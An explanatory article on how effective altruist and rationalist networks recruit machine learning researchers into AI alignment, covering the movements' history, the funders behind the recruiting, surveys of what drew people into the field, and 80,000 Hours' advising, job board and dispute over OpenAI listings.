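# How effective altruist and rationalist networks recruit machine learning researchers into AI alignment

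## The networks and why they recruit researchers

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is the main part of technical AI safety and takes skill in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The same skill qualifies a person for capabilities work, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful. Capabilities work employs far more people, and AI companies can pay some of them millions of dollars. Much of the effort to draw people into alignment instead has come from two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community.

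Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, with its own charities, conferences and student groups. The rationalist community is the people and institutions that grew up around LessWrong, a discussion site, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI. The researcher David Moss estimated in 2019 that EA had between 4,700 and 10,000 members, about 2,300 of them highly engaged, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. The field it recruits for was smaller. 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, counts a few dozen people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, few enough that a handful of student groups and a conference can matter a great deal.

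### How the two movements came to share a concern with AI

In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, originally aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky then examined this assumption for the first time and decided it was completely wrong. By about 2003, the institute had turned to the problem its staff called "Friendly AI" and researchers now call alignment.

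Few people at the time would have taken this problem seriously, so the institute tried to find people who would. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others began Overcoming Bias, a group blog on how to hold more accurate beliefs. Three years later Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, and started it off with a long series of daily essays, the Sequences, as Bloom recounts in *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019). The essays covered human reasoning, decision theory and morality as well as AI, so a reader who came for the essays on overconfidence would eventually encounter the argument about AI. MIRI lists the essays among Yudkowsky's "field-building efforts", and its leadership has said that building communities, including the rationalist community, was the institute's main focus from roughly 2006 to 2012. That description dates from 2024 and may make the motives seem clearer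 than they were, but it does mean that the rationalist community was at least partly a recruiting project from the beginning.

EA grew out of work on charitable giving. In 2007 two former finance workers, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, set up GiveWell to research which charities achieve the most per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill helped launch Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, in February 2011. The two Oxford projects needed a legal parent organization so that they could hire staff. They chose its name, "Centre for Effective Altruism", in a vote among 17 people, and the movement took its name from that choice.

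*Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (2022), by Anthis, a participant, describes EA as the merger between 2008 and 2012 of at least four overlapping groups, and counts MIRI and LessWrong together as one of them. On that account, concern with AI was part of EA from its founding. The movement's first survey, in 2014, partly supports this, since AI had a real following but global poverty had a larger one. Global poverty was the most popular cause, supported by 71% of respondents, while 54% supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). MIRI ranked fourth among respondents' charities, behind three that GiveWell recommended.

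Two events helped shift the balance. In 2013 staff from MIRI, GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and several other groups spent a week at the first EA Summit, in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The book, about the dangers of machines far more capable than people, turned many effective altruists towards AI safety.

Around 2015 the movement also changed what it asked of its members. Early on, many of its leaders recommended "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job in finance or technology and donating much of the salary. Then billionaires brought in large sums, and the central organisations began to think that people were scarcer than money. AI safety in particular had a small funding gap and a large need for deep technical expertise, according to the EA Forum. The movement began to recruit researchers, as opposed to donors,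 in earnest. A programmer who might once have been advised to keep their job and donate was now advised to change jobs.

### The organisations and the usual route

80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It publishes career guides, runs a podcast and a job board, and offers one-to-one calls with advisers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) maintains the movement's shared institutions, including the online EA Forum. Its EA Global conferences connect people who already know the movement's ideas with organisations that might employ them, and it also supports regional versions called EAGx. CEA supports hundreds of local groups, according to *About CEA*. Its *Building sustainable momentum* reports that the number of people engaging with its programmes rose by 20 to 25% in a year, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024.

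University groups are student societies that run reading groups, talks and retreats. Some cover EA as a whole, while others, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, cover only AI. Group houses are homes shared by members of these communities, and they don't need an organisation behind them. They are part of a wider pattern of close social ties. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, describes researchers in EA and rationalist circles who sometimes live with, date and talk online only with others in those circles.

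A typical path through these networks has five steps. First, a person comes across the ideas through a book, a LessWrong essay, a friend or a stall at a freshers' fair. This seldom changes anyone's plans on its own. The second step is repeated contact, through a weekly reading group or a year of podcasts, for example. The third is personal encouragement, when someone the person respects says "you should apply for this". In-person events seem to matter most at this step, perhaps because meeting many people who are changing careers makes the change look possible. The fourth step is training or a trial project, which might be an eight-week course or a few months of research under a mentor. This lets both sides test, without much commitment, whether the person is good at the work before the final step, which is a job.

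People skip steps and repeat them. Several organisations usually reach the same person, and each can honestly count that person among its successes, which matters when judging the evidence. The first contact may also have had little to do with the eventual decision. Someone who read *Superintelligence* at eighteen and changed career at twenty-six after a workshop could name either the book or the workshop as the cause.

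### The multiplier argument

People who think alignment is urgent usually cite the multiplier argument to explain why they spend time recruiting instead of doing alignment research. A researcher who works on alignment for a whole career contributes one career of work. If that researcher also spends a little time persuading an equally able friend to do the same, and the friend would otherwise have done nothing useful for the problem, the total is nearly two careers.

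The argument rests on two premises, one about the value of the direct work that the recruiter gives up, and one about how easily people of similar ability can be persuaded. Some simple algebra makes them explicit. Count the recruiter's own career of direct work as 1. Recruiting takes up a fraction *f* of it. The effort raises by *p* the probability that another person enters the field; that person's career there would be worth *r*, and the career they would have had otherwise would be worth *a*. Recruiting beats direct work when

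*p* × (*r* − *a*) > *f*.

The doubling in the simple version comes from setting *p* and *r* to 1 and the other two close to zero. Real values are less favourable. *p* is lower because most people who hear a pitch do nothing about it, and some who do act would have found the field anyway. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference it made compared with what the person would have done without it.

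80,000 Hours' main worked example is BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety. The courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot's team of seven would have added nearly 100 careers. At 1%, it would have added about ten.

The estimate depends on the 10%, which is an assumption. People who sign up for a course on AI safety are already interested in the subject. This creates selection bias, because the people studied differ systematically from the people one wants to know about. The two headcounts are also hard to reconcile. If the whole field had somewhat over 1,000 full-time workers in 2025, then 1,000 BlueDot alumni would be most of it. The field may have grown a great deal since, or the two counts may define a safety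 job differently. Or the course may have become a common step for people already entering the field, in which case its true effect could be well below 10%.

The premise about direct work gets less attention than it should. Researchers vary widely in ability, and an exceptional one with an idea nobody else would pursue gives up a lot by organising retreats instead. The value of a recruit also depends on who would have filled the job otherwise. 80,000 Hours reports that some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, few of them suitable, and that the gap between the best candidate and the second best is often large. Where the gap is small, one more good applicant adds little. The value of recruiting also depends on the value of the direct work it leads to, which may be close to nothing. MIRI, which did much to start the recruiting, now thinks it very unlikely that alignment research can advance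 quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and has put policy and public communication ahead of research. Someone who shares that view has much less reason to double the number of alignment researchers.

*Now What?*, a LessWrong post on field-building, mentions "the classic EA pyramid scheme argument", which is that if everyone recruits, nobody does the research. This is a weak objection to recruiting at present, because the field is nowhere near that point. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering AI safety, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026, and only about 300 fellows of other kinds. The argument is more useful as a warning about how to count recruits. A recruit who goes on to recruit others has produced no alignment research yet, so the value of a chain of such recruits depends entirely on the work of the researchers at the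 end of it.

### Who pays

The recruiting depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its team for capacity building, or field-building, which means bringing people into a field and training them, gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team's grantees include most of the programmes that anyone has tried to evaluate, among them 80,000 Hours, CEA, BlueDot Impact, many university groups, the research mentoring programme MATS, and Constellation, which runs a shared office in Berkeley. Coefficient Giving has also surveyed people in the field about what influenced them, partly to check on its own grants. Nearly all the figures on how well recruiting works therefore come from organisations with an interest in the results.

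Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder, moved about $60 million in 2025.

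The FTX Future Fund, part of the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, was a second major source of funding for less than a year. It had given CEA nearly $14 million by August 2022, compared with more than $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. FTX went bankrupt that autumn and the fund closed. The seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic, which floated on the stock market in November 2026, may become another source. They say they will give away 80% of their equity, as KQED reported in *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It is not yet known how much of that will go to AI safety, or to recruiting for it.

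### Switchers and early recruits

The networks can bring people into alignment at different stages of their careers. Switchers are already working in machine learning, or doing a doctorate in it, when they move to alignment. Early recruits meet the networks before specialising, often as students, and then train in machine learning to work on safety.

The values in the inequality above differ between switchers and early recruits. A switcher already has the needed skills, so *r* starts to accrue at once. If the person leaves capabilities work that the recruiter thinks is harmful, *a* is negative, and the recruiter values both the alignment work gained and the capabilities work ended. An early recruit needs years of training first, and may drop out or change interests along the way. Some will take their new skills into capabilities work, and so the recruiting will have enlarged the workforce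 it was competing with. But a student has fewer commitments to give up, and a programme that reaches one early may shape a whole career.

When an experienced researcher hears the argument for AI risk, compares it with what they know of real systems and changes jobs, that is some evidence that the argument survives expert scrutiny. A first-year student's agreement is weaker evidence, because the student cannot yet check the technical parts and will later learn the subject from people who already accept the argument. Complaints that the field is insular and that joining it resembles religious conversion therefore have more force if most alignment researchers were recruited early in their training.

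Some people fit neither description. A physicist who retrains after finishing a doctorate, for example, has already specialised, but in another field. Funders want such people too. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

The two main groups of recruits, people drawn to AI safety before they trained in machine learning and machine learning researchers who moved into safety later, can look identical from outside. For example, someone might read LessWrong at sixteen, decide that AI is the most important problem in the world, complete a doctorate in machine learning and then join an alignment team. Their CV would look like that of a machine learning researcher who moved into safety. Only someone who knew when they first encountered the ideas,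 and what they had planned to study before that, could tell that they were recruited early.

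## Surveys of what brought people into the field

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people in and around the field about what had influenced them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to EA, runs a much larger survey of the whole movement, including people with no connection to AI.

### The 2023 survey

The 2023 results came out only in 2026. Bergal (2026), a member of the funder's capacity-building team, used them in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* to argue that more people should take up such work. Of the 329 respondents, some worked at AI companies, some worked at technical, policy or capacity-building organisations, and some were early in their careers and looked promising to the funder. The team found them ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure.

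In one part of the questionnaire, respondents wrote down the four influences that had mattered most to their current careers. They had no list to choose from, and answers such as "my partner" were allowed. The team then sorted the answers by hand. A selection:

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
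| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| EA Forum | 11 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Altogether, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

The 60% figure covers only what the funder paid for, which is narrower than the two networks. It would presumably exclude someone whose only influence from them was an essay by Yudkowsky or a book by Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about charity inspired much of EA, so the share who named something from the networks was probably higher. But the figure can also overstate how much the networks mattered to some respondents. Everyone had four answers and one funded programme was enough to count, so a person who named a conference alongside a parent, a partner and a physics teacher is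 in the 60%.

Many more people named EA routes than rationalist ones. At most 49 people, or 15%, named Yudkowsky's writing or LessWrong, fewer than named 80,000 Hours. However, an EA funder chose the sample and would have known fewer of the people who read LessWrong for years but never attended an EA event.

The figure for MATS is probably low because most of the influences in the survey date from 2020 to 2022, when the programme was new and less prominent than it is today. The survey is best read as describing people who entered the field just before it began to grow quickly. Bergal warns against treating the results as current, and adds that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly, whereas people who joined before 2023 tended to come through EA.

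### The 2020 survey

The earlier survey is much more fully documented. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran it for Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, between September and November 2020. They wanted to reach people who did, or hoped to do, "longtermist priority work", the funder's loose term for the work it considered most important for the long-run future, including biosecurity and the growth of the EA movement as well as AI.

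Open Philanthropy found candidates for its questionnaire by asking well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good. As a guide, it asked advisers to imagine that something would magically bar a person from ever working in the field, and to consider whether they would give up a one-off donation of $150,000 to their second-favourite organisation to prevent it. Candidates also had to know EA well enough, or be close enough to someone in it, that a long and personal questionnaire would not seem strange to them. Some advisers worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about.

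The funder invited 242 people and offered each $200, to keep or give to charity. Although the questionnaire took perhaps three hours, 217 people completed it, a response rate of about 90%. Refusals therefore can't have distorted the results much, and any serious distortion would have come from the choice of whom to invite.

Respondents first listed whatever had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and then picked the four most important items. This produced 867 answers. Open Philanthropy judged that 45 to 50% of them had a clear connection to EA or neighbouring ideas, including rationalist ones. The rest, about half, were things like a supportive family or an open-minded temperament, even though an EA funder had selected the respondents.

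Rose also broke down the credit that went to specific people, organisations and other sources connected with the networks. Organisations received roughly 40% of it, individuals 30%, writings 15%, and groups and discussion sites 10%. The 30% for individuals covers only direct dealings, such as advice or an introduction, and some of these individuals mattered as much to respondents as whole organisations. This fits the account of personal encouragement as the step at which people change their plans. It also makes it hard to credit a programme, since the person who gave the advice may have worked for 80,000 Hours or may have been someone the respondent happened to meet at a conference.

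The way answers were categorised explains why groups and discussion sites received 10%, even though university groups came top in the 2023 result. Dozens of organisations shared the 40%, while local and student groups counted as a single item. Respondents in 2020 named EA groups more often than any other of the 34 organisations, writings and meeting places that the funder was tracking.

#### A few universities

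Respondents mentioned 66 groups. To compare them, Rose gave a group 1 point each time a respondent said it had slightly helped them to do good, 3 points if it had helped, and 10 if it had helped a lot, and subtracted points if it had hindered them. University groups received 64% of the points, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together received 44%.

Rose then repeated the calculation, weighting respondents by a small group of advisers' estimates of how much good each person's career was likely to do. With these weights, the university groups' share rose to 76%, and the four universities' share to 53%. Rose stresses that the weights are guesses, and people who had been involved longer tended to get higher ones.

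Better management may not fully explain why these four groups stood out. They were older than many other groups, some of which started in 2016 or later, so they had more time to produce people the advisers knew. The sample also leaned heavily towards elite universities in general. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the groups they credited. Organising a reading group can make someone more committed, but only a few of its members can have that role.

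#### How the wording changed the answers

Later in the questionnaire, respondents rated each item on the list of 34, and the ranking differed considerably from the one based on their unprompted answers. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th in the unprompted answers to first or second in the prompted ones. EA groups fell from first place, or a tie for it, to 4th or 7th.

Rose read 50 of the responses closely and found that about a fifth of these people had named one thing as a top influence in their own words, then ranked something else above it when shown the list. Open Philanthropy suspects that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it. A list can also remind people of influences they had forgotten, so prompted answers have some value. But the unprompted question behind the 2023 percentages is probably more reliable,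 at least when the organisation asking is on the list.

#### Negative reactions to rationalist items

Ten of the 34 items had some connection with the rationalist community. Respondents disliked these more often than the other items, and more often said they had been a hindrance. The pattern had exceptions, and some rationalist items were still influential. Yudkowsky's works were among the few items that did well on nearly every measure, and LessWrong came just behind.

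These complaints come from people who stayed, and Rose points out that anyone driven away altogether by the ideas or the community would not have been in the sample. The survey therefore can't show how many potential researchers read a few LessWrong posts, disliked the tone and did something else, though the complaints give some reason to think such people exist.

### The EA Survey and 80,000 Hours

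Nobody needs an invitation to take Rethink Priorities' survey. The organisers of the 2024 round, in *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, asked for answers from anyone who identified with effective altruism or engaged with it at all. About 1,850 people replied, according to Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

The results are favorable to 80,000 Hours, which quotes them in its own review of 2023 to mid-2025. Of the respondents, 59% said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in EA, more than for any other factor, and 34% put it among the largest influences on their ability to do good, behind only personal connections.

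The figure for 80,000 Hours was 59% in the EA Survey but 20% in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey. The gap mostly reflects differences in the questions. EA Survey respondents could tick any number of items on a list, and ticked nearly four on average. Coefficient Giving's respondents had to recall four influences without a list, and could name people such as their parents as well as organisations. The EA Survey question was also about joining EA rather than entering alignment, so the 59% can include someone who found EA through the 80,000 Hours podcast and now gives to animal charities.

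A more obvious worry is that 80,000 Hours helped distribute the survey, and 18.5% of respondents came to it through the organization. Without those respondents, the figure falls from 59% to 53%, and 80,000 Hours still ranks first.

Rethink Priorities also sorted about 1,200 answers from 2024 about how people had first heard of EA, which helps to separate recruiting from ordinary word of mouth. In 31% of them, someone had actively promoted the movement, for example with an advertisement or a talk. In another 24%, the person had come across something effective altruists had made, such as a book or website. The other 45% involved no outreach of either kind, and many of these people had heard of EA from a friend, though deliberate recruiting may have played a part later.

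The share of survey respondents who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong fell from 39% in 2014 to below 10% by 2024. This decline is weak evidence about LessWrong's importance to alignment, since its readers can go directly into AI safety without ever considering themselves effective altruists.

Influences that reach many people also discourage some of them. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 13% of respondents said that personal contacts had negatively affected their involvement, and 10% said the same of 80,000 Hours. These were the most common complaints, but both influences had helped far more people than they had discouraged. 57.5% of respondents selected none of the negative influences listed.

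### Age at first contact

The 2020 survey has the best evidence on whether the networks reached people who were already machine learning researchers or people who became researchers later. It asked respondents how old they were when they first heard of EA or related ideas, and about 90% answered. Open Philanthropy reports a median age of 20 and a mean of a little over 21, and 27% had heard of the ideas by the age of 18.

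Half of the respondents first encountered the ideas at 20 or younger, an age when hardly anyone is working in machine learning or doing a doctorate in it. The mean age was only 21, so many of the other half must have been students too. Most respondents therefore cannot have been established machine learning researchers when the networks first reached them.

Very few respondents first heard of effective altruism in places where machine learning researchers gather. Of 217 respondents, 79 (36%) heard of it through someone they knew personally, and no one person introduced more than two of them. School and university classes accounted for only about 4%, and almost all of these were philosophy classes, with just one in computer science. Others found the 80,000 Hours website while searching for advice on careers that do good, or picked up a leaflet at a fair for student societies.

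But this is evidence about first contact with EA, which need not have involved AI. The survey counted contact with any of the movement's ideas about doing as much good as possible. Someone who watched a talk by Singer on global poverty at 19, forgot about it, took a doctorate in machine learning because the subject was interesting, and then read a paper on alignment at 27 would be recorded as having made first contact at 19, even though that person is a switcher by any sensible standard.

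People also take time to act on what they have heard. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which had 2,166 valid responses, found that respondents in the wider movement said they had got involved at a median age of 24. The four years between 20 and 24 are not a precise measure of the delay, because the two samples differ. Open Philanthropy estimates that its respondents took two to four years from hearing of the ideas to being noticed by its advisers. Some people are already well into a doctorate at 24. Age is therefore a much better guide to when the networks first reached someone than to what that person was doing when they decided to work on AI safety.

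Respondents said, on average, that the best age to come across the ideas would have been about 16, four years earlier than most of them had. Many said that hearing about the ideas before university would have changed what they studied there. Open Philanthropy is wary of these answers because people tend to remember their younger selves as more like their present selves than they were. The answers still show that the ideas hadn't shaped many respondents' choice of degree.

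Early contact with the networks does not establish that they drew someone into machine learning. Consider a student who picks computer science for reasons unrelated to AI risk, first hears about AI risk in the second year, at age 20, and then does a doctorate in machine learning. The networks created a machine learning researcher if the student would otherwise have become a software engineer, but they changed only the research topic if the student was already heading for machine learning. About 68% of the respondents had studied a science, engineering or mathematical subject, so the second case could have been common.

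The selection method also made a low age more likely. The advisers sought people who had attracted attention since mid-2017 and were comfortable with EA. An established researcher who took up alignment in 2018 but preferred to keep a distance from EA was unlikely to be invited. Interviews with researchers recruited at machine learning conferences might include such people, but they would be rare in this sample however common they were in the field.

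### Technical researchers in the samples

All these results mix alignment researchers with other people. In 2020 Rose sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to do. The categories included technical AI work, AI policy, miscellaneous AI work (forecasters and some AI company staff), government policy, global priorities research and building the EA movement. About 15% of respondents could have gone into more than one category, and many were too young for anyone to tell what work they would end up doing. Rose published the influences and ages for the whole sample, without separate figures for the technical group.

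Only 39% of respondents held a doctorate or were working towards one in any subject, so people who switched into the field with a research degree can only have been a minority of the sample. The share with a doctorate in machine learning must have been smaller, probably much smaller.

The 2023 sample also mixes technical researchers with people in other roles, and Bergal doesn't break down the results by role either. Of the nine people whose life stories accompany the results, only four were doing or leading technical research. This mixture may well raise the figures for university groups and EA conferences, because the sample includes people who run them for a living, and someone who organises student groups has very likely been in one. If technical researchers were influenced less by groups and more by, say, a paper or a supervisor, the combined figures would not show it.

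In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed only technical alignment researchers. About 125 responded, mostly to questions about their opinions and personalities. More than half were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or longer. These figures are consistent with most people being recruited early, although a 28-year-old could have finished a doctorate first. AE Studio found almost all of its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many alignment researchers came through either site.

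### How far to discount the 60%

Coefficient Giving looked for respondents partly through the organisations it was evaluating, so people who had been through those organisations were more likely to be in the sample. In a hypothetical field of 900 people, 300 would name a funded programme among their top influences. If 60% of those 300 took the survey, because the programmes keep their addresses and the funder knows their names, and 20% of the other 600 did, the survey would have 180 respondents from the first group and 120 from the second. A funded programme would then be named by 60% of respondents, compared with 33% of the whole field.

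In general, if the observed share is *o* and people touched by the programmes are *k* times as likely to be in the sample, the true share is

*o* ÷ (*o* + *k* × (1 − *o*)).

If *o* is 60%, the true share is 43% when *k* is 2 and 23% when *k* is 5. Nobody knows what *k* was. The value of 3 is only an illustration, and for a funder with very wide contacts in a small field, the true value might be close to 1. To find out, someone would have to draw a sample that doesn't depend on the networks, for instance by asking the same question of everyone who published an alignment paper in a given year.

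Even at 33%, the programmes would look impressive, because it would be unusual for one funder's grants to be among the main career influences of a third of any profession. Discounting the figure from 60% to 33% matters more for claims about the field's make-up, because people who credit the funder's programmes would no longer be a majority.

Reweighting cannot correct for the absence of people who left, in either the 2020 or the 2023 survey. If a student group inspired one member to go into alignment and convinced ten others that the subject was absurd, the surveys would include the one member's praise but no complaints from the other ten. The surveys therefore can't help estimate *p* in the multiplier argument, the chance that an attempt at recruiting succeeds, because they count successes but not attempts.

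Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was running the survey, and their 2020 answers were not anonymous to it. Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of many people in the field, directly or through grants, and might later consider applications from almost any of the others. Bergal accepts that respondents in 2023 may have been thinking of the funder's programmes, and says that the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data. The 60% figure does not include any such correction. Open Philanthropy had good reason to want accurate answers, however, because it was deciding what to fund. In 2020 it urged people to criticise freely and advised readers to disregard its own high ranking.

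The hardest problem is that people are poor judges of what caused their own careers. In 2020 the funder asked respondents whether something else would have had a similar effect if a given influence had been missing, but they had no way to observe what would have happened. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, gives an unusually careful answer in Bergal's article. Hazell says that a grant and a fellowship were very important, but that without them Hazell would probably still have ended up in AI governance, later and less well prepared. In a survey, both would count as top influences. If most of the 60% are like Hazell, the programmes gained the field an extra year or two of work from each of them, rather than the whole career assumed in the multiplier argument.

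## Career advice from 80,000 Hours

A fifth of respondents named 80,000 Hours in the 2023 survey. For more than a decade, the organization has published its own estimates of how many careers it has changed. It spent about $10.4 million in 2024 and had 50 staff by spring 2026. It offers free advising calls, runs a job board, and searches for candidates on behalf of employers.

### From application to follow-up

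The application form for an advising call takes about ten minutes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice*, the advising team looks for people who make social impact one of their main career goals, want to work on the problems it considers most pressing, especially AI risk, and could excel in a demanding career. 80,000 Hours suggests that applicants first read its career guide, take an introductory EA course or read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and it is much more likely to accept people who have done something similar. A machine learning researcher who has never heard of EA is therefore unlikely to apply, and the call normally comes well after first contact with EA.

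80,000 Hours now uses software to decide some applications. It based the software's criteria on more than 6,000 calls and more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand. When staff are confident that the software's decision would match their own, the decision can take effect without anyone reading the application, though applicants may ask for it to be reconsidered.

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours gives these totals:

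| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

The last column is only a rough guide to the acceptance rate, since some people apply twice and others never book a call. 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022) put the share of applicants who got a call at about half, which is higher than the totals suggest. 80,000 Hours (2023) also reported that calls had tripled between 2020 and 2022, whereas the newer table shows a fivefold increase. The organisation says that changes in its tracking explain some such differences.

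Applications grew tenfold in four years, but calls grew less than fivefold because there were too few advisers. The four advisers working at the end of 2025 planned a total of about 300 calls for the next quarter, no faster than the pace of 2024. The larger audience has made advising more selective but not much bigger. This selectivity also makes the results harder to interpret, because the more carefully the team picks its advisees, the better they would have done without a call.

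Successful applicants then spend about an hour filling in a preparation document about which problems they want to work on and which careers attract them. Abigail Hoskin, writing as one of the advisers, reports that people consistently rate the document among the most valuable parts of the process, and she recommends it even to those who never speak to an adviser.

The call takes place by video. Hoskin explains that with someone early in their career, the adviser usually begins with the path the person is already on, then asks them to forget their own skills for a while and think about what the world needs. After discussing which problems matter most, they return to what the person is good at, which long-term paths might fit and what to do about any immediate decision. The call ends with a plan for the next week, month and year. This order probably makes people more likely to consider alignment,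 because they think about global problems, having just read a website that puts AI first, before they think about jobs that use a skill they already have, such as computer vision.

Advisers at 80,000 Hours try to persuade the people they speak to, and don't polish CVs or rehearse interviews. *Open position*, the organisation's 2026 advertisement for new advisers, describes conversations whose goal is often "to change how someone thinks about a problem". The job includes judging, during the call, which introduction or objection is most likely to change what the person does next.

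Introductions are the part of the service that would be hardest for an applicant to get from a website. According to 80,000 Hours' *Talk through what's happening in AI*, the service made more than 1,500 introductions in the past year to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators, or roughly one for every call. Zac Kenton, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, credits introductions to experts with a large part in getting an internship at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal.

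80,000 Hours stays in contact with some people after the call. Porteous, another adviser, says a typical day includes about three hours of calls and one hour of following up with earlier advisees. Former advisees can join an online group and let the organisation recommend them to employers. It has also made small grants to people who needed money to change careers.

80,000 Hours says that 95% of the people it has advised would recommend the service and that 76% changed their career plans to something with more impact. It gives no response rate for either figure, and the second covers changes in plans, which may not have led to changes in jobs.

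### The job board, headhunting and advertising

The job board lists about 5,000 roles a year. Clicks on its vacancies rose from about 147,000 in 2020 to 962,000 in 2024, and 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found a job, grant or volunteer project through it in 2024. That is about one for every 6,800 clicks, although the organisation thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times higher.

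In late 2025, 80,000 Hours asked 91 organisations how useful its job board was to them. Its *Half-year update* reports that the team learned of about 181 further placements, and that about 21% of the top candidates at the 45 organisations that gave usable answers had come from the board. The number of weaker applicants had also grown. Without the board, employers would lose some strong candidates, but others would have seen the same vacancies elsewhere.

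80,000 Hours runs a headhunting service, in which a hiring manager describes a role and the organisation sends a list of people who might suit it. It paused the service in 2021 because headhunting seemed less cost-effective than advising, then restarted it in 2023. By September 2025 it had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference. That is about one placement for every twenty searches, but more than half of the searches took place in 2025, too recently for many to have produced a hire.

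In the 15 cases from 2025 counted as making a difference, the employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering and who had not applied by another route. This is good evidence that the employer would not otherwise have found the person, but it doesn't show what the person would have done instead. Someone who moved from one safety organisation to another would count as much as someone who left a job in advertising technology, even though the first move may give the field only a better match, while the second adds a researcher.

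The service has since grown. In a hiring notice from summer 2026, De Santis reports more than 40 placements since 2025, and 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter. The team searches a database of over 16,000 people, but about half of the people employers hired for these roles had never been in it, though they may still have had ties to EA.

Advertising was the least successful of these efforts. Over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsored YouTube videos. Its newsletter list roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, to about 563,000 subscribers. But an internal analysis in 2025 found that attracting especially promising users through advertisements cost more than the team wanted, and 80,000 Hours cut its annual marketing spending from about $3 million to $1 million. It now puts more effort into its own videos, one of which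 had over 10 million views by May 2026, according to Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours. It is unclear whether those viewers are more likely to become researchers.

In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) observed that its most promising readers almost always needed some in-person contact before making a large career change.

### The dispute over jobs at OpenAI

The job board has long listed openings at the companies building the most capable AI systems, and for a time these included jobs outside safety. As late as February 2024, a staff member defended the practice, arguing that such a job could be the best next step for some readers because working at a leading company would teach them a lot and give them useful contacts.

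That May, several safety researchers left OpenAI, some saying publicly that they had lost confidence in it. Others accused the company of breaking a promise to give computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people. It also emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. 80,000 Hours narrowed its OpenAI job listings to information security and direct safety work.

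Critics on LessWrong and the EA Forum thought this was not enough, and in July 2024 they called for the job board to drop OpenAI altogether. They argued that a company with this record could call almost any job "alignment", including work that mainly improved its products, and that 80,000 Hours was taking the job descriptions at face value. They accepted that some people might do good there, but only if they were unusually independent and understood what kind of company they were joining, and such people would already know about OpenAI. The critics thought a listing was most likely to sway less experienced readers, who would take it as a sign of approval despite any disclaimers.

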